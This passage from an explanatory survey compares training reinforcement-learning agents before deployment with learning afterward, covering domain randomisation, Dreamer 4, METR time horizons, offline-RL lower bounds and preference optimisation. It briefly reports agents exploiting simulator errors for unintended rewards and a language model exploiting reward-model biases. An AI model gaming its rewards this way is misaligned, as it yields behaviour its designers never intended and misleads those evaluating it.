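All three controllers kept the average temperature in the comfortable range on at least 97% of days. Pre-training cut emissions by 23% in the offices compared with PEARL, the best of the agents that learned only after deployment, but by less than 3% in the other two buildings. The pre-trained agent used a standard algorithm, with settings tuned to each building. When the same algorithm started without pre-training, it missed the comfortable range in the seminar centre on 29% of days.

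The comparison evaluates training before deployment under the best possible conditions, because the pre-trained agent was tested in the same simulator it had practised in. A real building would differ from its simulator, and Jeen writes that an engineer can need months or years to make a simulator accurate.

### Randomised physics and the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a simulator and the world it imitates. It includes the mismatches in friction, camera images and sensor delays mentioned earlier. Behdin and colleagues add mass and inertia, which engineers cannot model exactly, and the noise of real sensors. Even small differences can ruin a policy, because reinforcement learning agents fit their training environment so closely. Jeen notes that agents often find errors in that environment and exploit them for rewards the designers never intended.

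The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the agent in many versions of the simulator:

1. Engineers list the properties they are unsure of, such as floor grip, load weight and sensor delay, and give each one a range.
2. At the start of every practice run, the simulator draws a value for each property.
3. The agent attempts the task without seeing these values.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return over many draws.
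5. The developers freeze the policy and try it on the real robot. If it fails, they correct the ranges and train again.

If $\xi$ stands for one draw of all the properties, the aim is

$$\pi_{\text{rand}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)} \big[ V_\pi^{\xi}(s_0) \big].$$

This is an average over possible environments, as in the definition of Bayes-optimal behaviour, with the engineers' ranges as the prior. The result therefore depends on how well the engineers chose those ranges.

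Suppose the warehouse robot saves 4 seconds by taking a corner fast, but on a slippery floor it also drops its bin and loses 30 seconds. If one simulated floor in five is slippery and the robot cannot tell which kind it is on, a fast corner loses 2 seconds on average (0.2 × 30 − 4), so training produces a robot that takes every corner slowly. It never drops a bin, but it wastes 4 seconds at every corner on dry floors. If only one simulated floor in ten were slippery, a fast corner would gain 1 second on average, and the frozen robot would keep dropping bins in any slippery warehouse. A robot whose policy has memory could detect its first skid and slow down afterwards.

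Randomisation can prepare a policy for the properties that engineers vary in training, but it does not guarantee that the policy will handle values outside the chosen ranges or effects that the engineers left out. Jeen tested this with simulated robots. The training data came from robots with mass and damping at half or one and a half times the usual values. The tests used the usual values, which lie inside that range, and double the usual values, which lie outside it. Memory greatly improved performance when the physics changed, but the method still relied on training data from many agents that had explored under different physics.

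Behdin and colleagues accept that these techniques help, but say that policies still need real-world data to perform reliably. Their main figure, the hundredfold cut in the number of real grasps a robot needs, dates from 2019, so it shows that the gap can shrink but is a poor guide to how large it is now. Their example of an industrial arm is stronger evidence. The arm's joints wear and its accuracy drifts, even though repeating one movement all day seems ideal for a frozen policy. Engineers could vary the wear during training, as with the rusting pendulum, but they would have to guess how far it will go before someone services the arm.

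### Learning the simulator from recordings

An agent can learn a simulator when nobody can write a good one by hand. Such a simulator, called a world model, is a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next from its past observations and the action it takes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which trained inside a world model and was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. Earlier agents had obtained diamonds only by practising in the game itself. Getting a diamond requires gathering materials and crafting a series of better tools, which takes experienced players 20 minutes on average, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

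The data consisted of 2,541 hours of play by paid human players, with video and a record of every action. Training had three phases:

1. **Learning the world.** One network compresses each video frame into a short code. A second network receives codes mixed with noise, along with the player's actions, and learns to recover the clean codes. It can then start from pure noise and generate the next frame for whatever action the agent chooses. It does this fast enough for a person to play inside it in real time on a single chip.
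2. **Learning to imitate.** The researchers marked the moments at which players completed any of 20 tasks. For each task, the agent learned to predict the action a player would take next and whether a reward would follow.
3. **Practising.** Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses actions, the world model generates the consequences, and the reward predictor from the second phase scores them. The world model stays frozen while the policy improves.

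In the third phase, the agent compares the return after each imagined action with the return it expected. Actions that did at least as well as expected go into a set $D^+$, and the rest into $D^-$. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi(a|s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi(a|s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big].$$

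The first term makes disappointing actions less likely, and the second makes successful ones more likely. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two sets have equal weight. The third term, with $\beta = 0.3$, penalises the policy's distance from the imitation policy $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, measured over the $N$ imagined situations. Without this penalty, the policy could drift into situations absent from the recordings, where the world model's predictions are least reliable.

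Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agents in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. The agent started each episode with no equipment in a new random world.

| Agent | Recorded play | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, from OpenAI | 270,000 hours of YouTube video, with actions labelled by software | Imitation | Sticks in 53% of episodes, little beyond |
| Agent built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model | Relevant parts of the 2,541 hours | Imitation | Iron pickaxe in 11% |
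| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | Imitation, then practice in the world model | Iron pickaxe in 29%, diamond in 0.7% |

The comparison with VPT favors Dreamer 4, because only Dreamer 4 received a sequence of prompts leading it through the intermediate tasks. A fairer comparison is with Dreamer 4's own policy before the third phase, which had the same data, network and prompts. Practice in the world model raised the success rate and shortened the time to each milestone, and it helped more with harder milestones. This is good evidence that an agent can improve on its human examples by trial and error without acting in the real environment.

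Seven successful episodes in a thousand is still far from optimal play, and the world model may be part of the reason. To test its accuracy, the researchers had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, against 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to fill in large structures that the player had not built. But Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change. To guarantee a loss of at most 2% on a task of 24,000 steps, the earlier bound requires a model that errs no more than once in 2.4 million steps. A long task does leave little room for serious errors, but a useful model can be much less accurate than that, because the bound assumes that any error could ruin the whole run.

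The rules of Minecraft also stayed the same between the recordings and the test, so Dreamer 4 does not test how a frozen policy performs when the environment changes. It does show that practice in a learned simulator can replace some practice in the real environment.

### What language-model agents achieve with fixed weights

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* compares Dreamer 4's training to that of large language models, which also learn from a large and varied dataset and then practise on sequences they generate themselves. Developers usually keep a language model's weights fixed once it is in use, so these models are a much broader test of what training before deployment can achieve.

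The evaluation group METR measures AI models' progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Each advance came from a new model rather than from an old one that improved while in use. But if developers trained the new models partly on records of the old ones in use, some of this progress would count as learning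 after deployment, done in slow batches.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

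Performance is also weaker on work that a program cannot score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' results drop substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

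*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This resembles the reality gap in robotics, with benchmark tasks in place of the simulator. This gap does not show that the models need to learn on the job. They may lack knowledge that only experience at a particular company would give them, but they may equally lack general skills, such as judgement about ill-defined problems, that better training could supply before release.

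### Whether laboratory leaders think learning on the job is needed

In the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whether AI systems need to keep learning on the job, as a video editor does over months of finding out what a presenter and an audience like. Amodei said that two existing methods "may just be enough" for AI systems at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center". One is broad training, which gives a model far wider knowledge than any person has. The other is in-context adaptation. A model can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which Amodei compared to days or weeks of human reading.

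Amodei's confidence in broad training comes from the early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and could continue a list of house sizes and prices, roughly performing a statistical regression it had never seen. Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning. Developers train on many tasks so that the model will generalise to others, without trying to cover every skill it might need.

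As evidence from current work, Amodei said that engineers using Anthropic's coding agent seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code itself is a written record of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei replied that this supports the case for in-context adaptation, since the model can read in one session what takes a new employee months to learn. Together, these points suggest that a frozen model can do without long experience where the relevant knowledge is already written down. But people often don't write down what they know, such as an editor's sense of a presenter's taste. Amodei answered that the model could study past edits and ask the staff, but it would then be gathering information after deployment, even if its weights stayed fixed.

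Amodei was also defending a weaker claim than that such an agent would perform as well as possible. "Enough" in the interview means enough to produce trillions of dollars in revenue and most of the effects on society that Amodei expects, and an agent could do that while performing well below its best possible level. Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells models of this kind. But the company is working on continual learning too, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

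Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is less confident in the present approach. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to truly general AI. His disagreement with Amodei is partly about the goal, since a model can be worth a lot of money without being generally intelligent.

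### How much of the world training can cover

The case for training beforehand depends on training being broad enough for the agent to generalise to whatever it meets in use. Jeen contrasts two relevant hypotheses. One is the big world hypothesis, that the world will always be too complex for an agent to simulate. The other is the platonic representation hypothesis, from Huh and colleagues, that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. If the second is right, a large enough learned simulator would come close to the real world, and a policy trained in it would work there without further practice.

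Huh and colleagues observed that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models get larger. They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer solutions work as a model has to handle more tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one, and deep networks favour simple explanations of their data. But Javed and Sutton argue that more computing power also makes the world harder to simulate, because better sensors record more detail and other agents become more complex. A simulator can treat a beginner's Go moves as nearly random, but to simulate AlphaZero it has to reproduce AlphaZero's policy.

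Even if the networks do converge, they may converge only on general regularities, such as how objects fall or how sentences fit together. A deployed agent also needs particular facts, such as which aisle is blocked this morning, and shared structure cannot supply facts that did not exist during training. The platonic hypothesis therefore supports the claim that an agent can learn its skills before deployment more than the claim that it needs no new information afterward.

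An experiment with Dreamer 4 shows that a world model can apply what it has learned about actions to places it has only seen on video. Minecraft has two dimensions, the Nether and the End, that look nothing like its ordinary landscape. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on video from all three places but gave it the players' actions only for the ordinary landscape. On two measures of image similarity, it still achieved 76% and 80% of the gain in the other dimensions that it would have had with all the actions. This is encouraging for training before deployment, because video without recorded actions is plentiful. But when the researchers left out the Nether videos, the model predicted the Nether poorly, so its knowledge of actions did not make up for never having seen the place.

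Further learning may not fill a gap left by training, however. Jeen let agents with general-purpose training keep learning through 250,000 steps of interaction, and none of the methods consistently improved on its starting performance. These were research agents on simulated control tasks, and other algorithms might have improved. But anyone who wants to replace a frozen policy with one that keeps learning has to show both that the policy has something left to learn and that the learning works.

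## Can a fixed dataset teach everything the agent needs?

When no good simulator exists, developers can still train an agent before deployment by offline learning from a fixed dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the examples of clinical treatment, online education and recommendation systems, where the environment includes patients, students or customers whom nobody can simulate accurately. A hospital or shop can instead record its normal operations without changing how anyone makes decisions. How much an agent can learn from these records depends mainly on which actions they contain.

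### A lock with twenty steps

Consider an electronic lock with 20 steps. At each step the agent presses left or right. One press is correct, and the other ends the attempt and resets the lock. The agent can see which step it has reached, but it earns a reward only when the lock opens.

A logging policy that presses at random opens the lock about once in $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) episodes. Half of its episodes end at the first press, and a log of a thousand episodes will almost certainly contain no success.

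An agent that chooses each attempt based on earlier ones needs at most 21 attempts. It guesses the first press, and if the guess is wrong, the other press must be correct. On the next attempt, it repeats the presses it has learned and guesses the next one. It can fail only once at each of the 20 steps, so it fails at most 20 times, and 10 times on average.

An offline learner can reason from failures in the same way. From 1,000 random attempts it can usually work out the first ten or so presses, because about one attempt in a thousand gets that far, but it learns nothing about the remaining steps. The random policy keeps trying early steps that can already be worked out from the log, while the active agent always goes straight to the first step it hasn't worked out.

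### How much passive data the hardest problems need

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, turned this example into a general theorem. Somebody fixes a logging policy in advance, without knowing the environment, and the policy picks each action from the current state alone. It runs for a number of episodes, and a learner then has to produce a good policy from the log. Even with the best logging policy, some environments require a number of episodes of at least the order of

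$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

As before, $A$, $S$ and $H$ are the numbers of actions, states and steps per episode. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable shortfall from the best possible return. The full statement also has a factor of $\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure the designers will accept.

The lock has $A = 2$, $H = 20$ and $S = 21$, with one state for each step and one for a finished attempt, so the exponent is 20. The exponent is the smaller of $S-1$ and $H$ because a long lock needs a new state for every step and enough steps to visit them all. With only three states, the lock can require at most two correct choices before the reward, even if an episode lasts a thousand steps. Offline learning therefore remains practical if either $S$ or $H$ is small.

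The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from noise. In the proof, opening the lock gives a random reward whose average is either $2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$, and the learner has to find out which. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the proof requires about 20 sightings of the reward. Each sighting takes about a million random episodes, or 21 million in all. An active agent would find the combination within 20 failures and could then open the lock as many times as needed to measure the reward.

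A different logging policy would not avoid this. In every state, any policy takes at least one action with probability $1/A$ or less, and the hardest lock for that policy is made of those actions. A policy that presses left 90% of the time does well on locks that mostly need left, but it opens a lock of 20 rights only once in $10^{20}$ episodes on average. Pressing uniformly at random gives the best worst-case performance across all possible locks. With this data, a simple learner that estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them needs close to the theoretical minimum amount of data.

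A nearly optimal starting policy does not help in the worst case either, because its data can be useless for improving it. Suppose opening the lock earns 0.2 on average and leaving it alone earns nothing. A policy that never touches the lock is already within 0.2 of the best possible return, but its log contains no information about the combination. To halve the shortfall, a learner still needs an exponential number of episodes.

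Xiao and colleagues prove that when an agent runs indefinitely and aims for the highest average reward, no finite number of passive episodes is enough for every environment. For a log of any given size, the reward may depend on an event so rare that the log would probably miss it. An agent with unlimited time would still reach that event eventually, so it affects the long-run average.

These results concern the worst environments, and many problems are easier. Choosing between two routes to the packing table is a single decision, so the exponent is one, and the robot can learn about as much from a log of randomly chosen trips as from its own trials. Task length also matters less if the learner can start from any state, as many simulators allow. It could then find the lock's whole combination with twenty presses, one at each step.

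### Problems too large for a table

Most practical problems have too many states to list. Agents therefore describe each state and action by a set of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and estimate value with a formula. The simplest formula is linear:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ unknown numbers. It seems reasonable to hope that about $d$ well-chosen data points would be enough to find them. Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an offline learner may instead need roughly

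$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

data points, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The learner in this result has every advantage except that it cannot act on what it finds. The linear formula is exactly right. A helper who knows the full range of possible environments picks the best dataset for telling them apart. For every data point, the learner gets the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next, as if it had repeated the action infinitely often.

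The difficulty arises because the value of an action includes the value of whatever follows it. If $\phi^+$ stands for the features of the next state and action, each data point gives the equation

$$(\phi - \gamma \phi^+)^\top \theta = r.$$

The learner measures $\theta$ along $\phi - \gamma\phi^+$ instead of the intended direction $\phi$. In the hard environments, $\gamma\phi^+$ cancels the informative part of $\phi$ unless $\phi$ falls in one small region whose position depends on the environment. The number of possible regions grows exponentially with $d$, and a fixed dataset has to include a point in every one.

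In Zanette's construction, the agent can take a guaranteed return of 1/2 or choose a direction in a $d$-dimensional space. In one version, a narrow cap of directions leads to a return of up to 1. In the other, every direction gives a return of 0. The two versions produce identical data outside the cap, so a learner whose dataset misses the cap can't tell which version it faces. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 21 dimensions, the detailed form of the bound comes to about 13 trillion data points.

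An agent that can react to its results needs 22 tries. It can work out where the cap is from the first 21, because the chance of reaching the next state depends on how close the chosen direction is to the cap's centre. It uses the last try to test whether there is a reward inside. An offline learner could also locate the cap from the same 21 results, but it couldn't test for a reward there without one more round of data collection.

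This result does not apply to problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. There, the helper can include each pair once, and the exact feedback then describes the whole environment. With exact feedback, the difficulty also disappears when episodes have a fixed length, because the learner can work backwards from the last step. Zanette adds that even knowing the correct form of the value function may not make up for being unable to act.

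### When a fixed dataset is enough

Both theorems assume that whoever collects the data does not know how to behave well in the environment. If someone who knows the combination opens the lock once while the recorder is running, one episode is enough. Theorists call this property coverage. Jiang and Xie measure it with a ratio:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

The numerator is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps weighted less. The denominator is the share of the dataset with that action in that state. The ratio is 1 if the dataset matches the policy's behaviour exactly, and infinite if the policy does anything that the dataset leaves out.

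For the lock, ignoring the discount, a policy that knows the combination spends 5% of its presses on the last step. In a random log, the average attempt lasts two presses, and the last correct press makes up about one press in 2.1 million, so the ratio of the two shares is about 105,000. If one logged attempt in ten came from someone who knew the combination, the ratio would be 1.9. Under suitable conditions, the data needed to estimate a policy's value to a given accuracy grows in proportion to this ratio, so the random log would need about 55,000 times as many presses as the mixed log to reach the same accuracy.

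A dataset can have good coverage even if no single episode is good from start to finish. Suppose a wrong press deducted a point but let the attempt continue. Ten random attempts would then have a 96% chance of including both presses at all 20 steps. The learner could piece together the combination even if no attempt contained all of it. The original lock is hard because early mistakes prevent the logging policy from reaching later steps, not simply because it has many steps.

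Some methods don't use this. Importance sampling evaluates a new policy by reweighting complete episodes from the old one. For each step, it divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's, and the episode's weight is the product of these ratios. If the new policy makes a fixed sequence of 20 presses and the log came from random presses, almost every episode gets a weight of zero and a rare one gets a weight of about a million, so the estimate is extremely noisy. Methods that take into account when different episodes pass through the same state avoid this "curse of horizon".

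In large problems, good coverage is still not enough. A common algorithm repeatedly fits a value function to targets calculated from the previous fit. Jiang and Xie cite a proof that this can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter formula that can represent the correct answer exactly. The formula must also be able to represent every intermediate target, a condition called Bellman completeness. A richer formula usually fixes a poor fit in supervised learning, but here it can make the problem worse because it adds new functions whose targets the formula may be unable to represent.

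A log that covers only the best policy creates another problem, which is that the learner can easily overrate actions it has seen a few times by luck. The standard remedy is pessimism. The learner subtracts a margin from each estimate, and the margin shrinks as the number of records $m(s,a)$ grows:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \frac{b}{\sqrt{m(s,a)}}.$$

It then picks the action with the highest reduced estimate. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a margin of this form in its analysis. In the warehouse, the log might contain 900 trips by the long route, averaging 60 seconds, and four by the short route, averaging 40. With $b$ set to 60 seconds, the adjusted times are 62 seconds for the long route and 70 for the short one, so the robot takes the long route. If the log had 400 trips by the short route with the same average, the adjusted time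 would be 43 seconds and the robot would take the short route.

For problems with a linear structure, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that no method can do much better than a pessimistic one with the same data, even if coverage is poor. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that data covering one good policy is enough if the learner is pessimistic, Bellman completeness holds, and an assumption about rewards is met. Weaker assumptions, which require only that the learner's formula can represent one policy's value, are not enough.

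Pessimism makes good use of the log but cannot add the data it lacks. If the four fast trips were typical, the pessimistic robot loses 20 seconds on every trip, and once its developers freeze the policy, it never collects the records that would correct the mistake. Agents that can explore often add the margin instead of subtracting it, which makes little-known actions look attractive, and then try those actions to find out whether they are any good.

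The coverage ratio also assumes that the log records everything relevant about the state. If the human drivers could see the dock and the robot cannot, that assumption is false, and more data of the same kind would not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the missing condition sequential exchangeability, which means roughly that the recorded history accounts for whatever influenced both the choices and their results.

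How often real logs have good coverage is an open question. Xiao and colleagues say that successful offline learning experiments nearly always use data from a slightly randomised near-optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic. That may be too harsh, since many companies and hospitals have records of skilled people at work, and Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in Minecraft by starting from such recordings. But such records cover only the best current practice, and if the best possible policy differs from it in ways nobody has tried, the ratio for that policy is infinite.

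### Passive and active learners compared

In a 1963 experiment, the psychologists Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things, but only one controlled the pair's movements. Only the active animal developed normal vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapted this experiment to two game-playing agents. Both had the same network design and learned from the same data in the same order. The active agent chose the moves that produced the data, while the passive agent only learned from that data.

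On 57 Atari video games, the passive agent generally performed far worse, a result known as the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations, averaged over the games. Their value estimates were mostly similar for moves the active agent usually made, but much less so for moves it rarely made. When the active agent overrates a move, it tries the move, gets a worse result than it predicted and corrects its estimate. The passive agent can't try the moves it overrates, so it doesn't get this correction.

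A harsher test gave both agents the same starting point. The researchers trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy kept training on those games. The copy started with a policy close to the best these agents achieved and learned from that policy's own behaviour, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. As it trained, its estimates stayed accurate for common moves but drifted for rare ones, and it began to choose rare moves that it overrated.

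Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the conditions to find the cause. Having the passive agent learn from the active agent's value estimates instead of its own closed only a small part of the gap. More training on the same data made things worse. More random moves in the data helped, as the theory of coverage predicts, and so did a larger store of past games. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and vanished when half did.

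The study does not show what the best offline methods can do, because it used a standard algorithm designed for active learning, with no pessimism. Its networks were also small by today's standards, and the problem was milder in wider ones. The copied agent's collapse is not evidence against freezing a policy, because the frozen original kept playing well and only the copy, which continued to train on a fixed kind of data, got worse.

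Two years later, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argued that an agent can learn how to experiment just by watching. In their simplest task, five variables influence one another through hidden links that change every episode. The agent first has five steps in which it can set variables and observe the effects. The experimenters then tell it which variable to make as large as possible. The agent trained only by imitating records of an expert testing each variable in turn and then using the results.

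To check that the agent had learned more than particular links, the researchers removed from the training data every case where variable D influenced variable E, then tested the agent in environments where D was the main influence on E. The agent set the variables, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. A larger version had ten variables, five of which were relevant in any episode. The agent tested the right five there too, even when it had never encountered that combination.

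The same team tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these properties. Chinchilla could handle cases where the third determined the reward, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

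The agents could do this because the data contained an expert's experiments and because they could run their own experiments at test time. Observing alone was not enough. The tasks were small, and Lampinen and colleagues say they expect active training to produce more robust strategies. Their result does not contradict the theorems, which concern knowledge of a particular environment. Recordings of people opening other locks do not reveal this lock's combination, but if they show people methodically working out the combinations, they could teach an agent to do the same. The agent could then open a new lock within 21 attempts without any change to its weights.

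### Language models trained on their own attempts

The word "offline" often has a different meaning in research on language models, where the actions are the words of an answer. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), for example, has a model write answers, keeps the ones that a checker accepts and trains the model on them once. It calls this a form of offline reinforcement learning, although the fixed dataset consists of the model's own attempts.

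Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much it matters whether those attempts are recent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a method called direct preference optimisation. For each prompt $x$, the method takes a better answer $y_c$ and a worse answer $y_r$ and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

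This makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, compared with a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the answers or when, so the researchers could keep the method the same and vary only how often the current model wrote new ones.

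| Source of the training answers | Correct on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Starting model, never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | Training too unstable |
| Refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Refreshed at every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Math500 is a set of math problems with checkable answers. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and its win rate is how often a judge, here a version of GPT-4, prefers the model's answer to a standard one. Fresh attempts improved results on both, with a much larger gain on AlpacaEval. But the answers did not have to be completely fresh. The differences between the refreshed versions on Math500 could be due to chance.

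A likely reason is that a model's mistakes change as it learns, so the original model's attempts no longer reflect what the current one does. This resembles the tandem effect, but all the answers in the fixed dataset came from the same model at an earlier stage. The study therefore measures the effect of learning from stale attempts, not from other people's data. It also tested only one model, and the separate reward model that ranked the open-ended answers was biased towards long ones. The win rate corrects for length, so this bias probably explains only part of the gain.

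*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) comes closer to comparing a model's own attempts with other people's data. It trained models to follow instructions in Norwegian, which has relatively little training material. One approach used supervised training on translated examples, and another had the model write its own answers and learn from a judge's scores. The base model, training data and number of samples were kept as similar as possible, and five native speakers compared the results. The paper reports that training on the model's own outputs maintains fluency. Those outputs start from the Norwegian the model already knows, while translated text can teach it phrasing typical of translations.

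Stored attempts can still be useful alongside new ones. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), language-model agents trained on an equal mix of new and stored attempts did as well as agents trained only on new ones, with half as many samples. In an otherwise very different experiment, the tandem effect also disappeared when half the data was self-generated.

Fixed datasets have practical advantages too. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), which trains a mathematical reasoning model, generates every answer once, before training begins. The paper argues that this is more stable and lets developers try different settings without generating new answers. It acknowledges that the best examples in the dataset generally limit the result, and recommends the approach for models that are already strong. Such models are more likely to produce good answers for the dataset.

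*CroCo* (2026) compared the two approaches on Danish tasks and found that the fixed dataset worked better. Training on fixed preference data raised the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps, and the gain lasted, while training on fresh attempts left the score within 0.2 of where it began. The paper attributes this to the model learning to exploit the biases of a separate reward model, which scored its new answers throughout training. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model for open-ended requests and found the opposite, so using one cannot by itself explain the result. How well the reward model scores Danish answers may matter more, since fresh attempts help only if the feedback on them is reliable.

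Developers can combine a fixed dataset with the agent's own exploration. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline preference data guarantees a good model only if it resembles the output of a model that is already optimal. Adding exploration relaxes this requirement, and the old data reduces the number of new comparisons people must make. In the lock example, a log of 1,000 random attempts is not enough to open the lock, but it usually reveals about ten presses, so an active agent then needs at most 11 attempts instead of 21.

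### Whether the interaction must come after deployment

The gap between 21 attempts and a million is the same whether or not all locks of one model share a combination. If they do, the developers can buy one, let the agent practise on it in a workshop and deploy a frozen policy that opens every other lock at the first attempt. If each lock has its own combination, practice cannot reveal the one on a customer's door, so the agent has to make some of its attempts there.

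None of the theorems or experiments separates these cases. Xiao and colleagues and Zanette compare fixed data with interaction, but their mathematics does not represent deployment. The Atari agents played in an emulator, where losing a game did no harm. The language models learned from automatic checkers and reward models before deployment. Even the human comparisons in Bose and colleagues' method could come from paid raters before release.

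These results support learning after deployment only if the place of use contains something the developers cannot reproduce beforehand. Medicine is a plausible example, since Jiang and Xie doubt that anyone can simulate patients accurately, although a clinical trial lets an agent learn from real patients before its general release. The trial can show which treatment works best on average and for recognisable groups, but not how a patient who was not in it will respond to a drug if nothing in that patient's records predicts the response.

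## Can a frozen policy do the adapting?

After deployment, an agent can work out the combination of a customer's lock in 21 attempts without changing its weights, as long as it remembers which presses failed and acts on that memory. Whether an agent must learn after deployment is therefore a separate question from whether its weights must change, and part of the disagreement between Sutton and Amodei is only about the weights.

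### Two routes, ten attempts

Suppose a robot starts work in a warehouse with two routes to the packing table, one of which ends at a locked gate. The company's data leave the two routes equally likely to be the open one. The robot has ten attempts, each with one bin, and an attempt fails if the robot meets the gate. A policy that commits to one route delivers either ten bins or none, which averages 5. A policy that tries one route and switches after a failure delivers ten bins if its first guess is right and nine if it is wrong:

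$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 9 = 9.5.$$

As with the robot that tried the short route once, the developers can write this rule in advance and freeze it.

More generally, suppose the likelier route is open with probability $p$ and the robot has $N$ attempts. A robot that starts with that route and switches after a failure makes, on average, $(N-1)(1-p)$ more deliveries than one that never switches. With ten attempts, the gain is 4.5 deliveries at $p = 0.5$ but 0.9 at $p = 0.9$. Adaptation is therefore less valuable when the robot has better data before deployment and more valuable when it has a longer working life.

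Whether this robot is "learning" depends on how we describe it. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, an agent learns as long as it keeps switching among a set of simpler agents, called a basis. If the basis contains "always left" and "always right", the robot has learned when it switches after a failure. But if the basis contains every possible weight setting of a network with memory, the whole robot is a single member of the basis and never switches, so it does not count as learning. The same ambiguity applies to every frozen policy with a memory, because we can describe any agent as switching within some basis.

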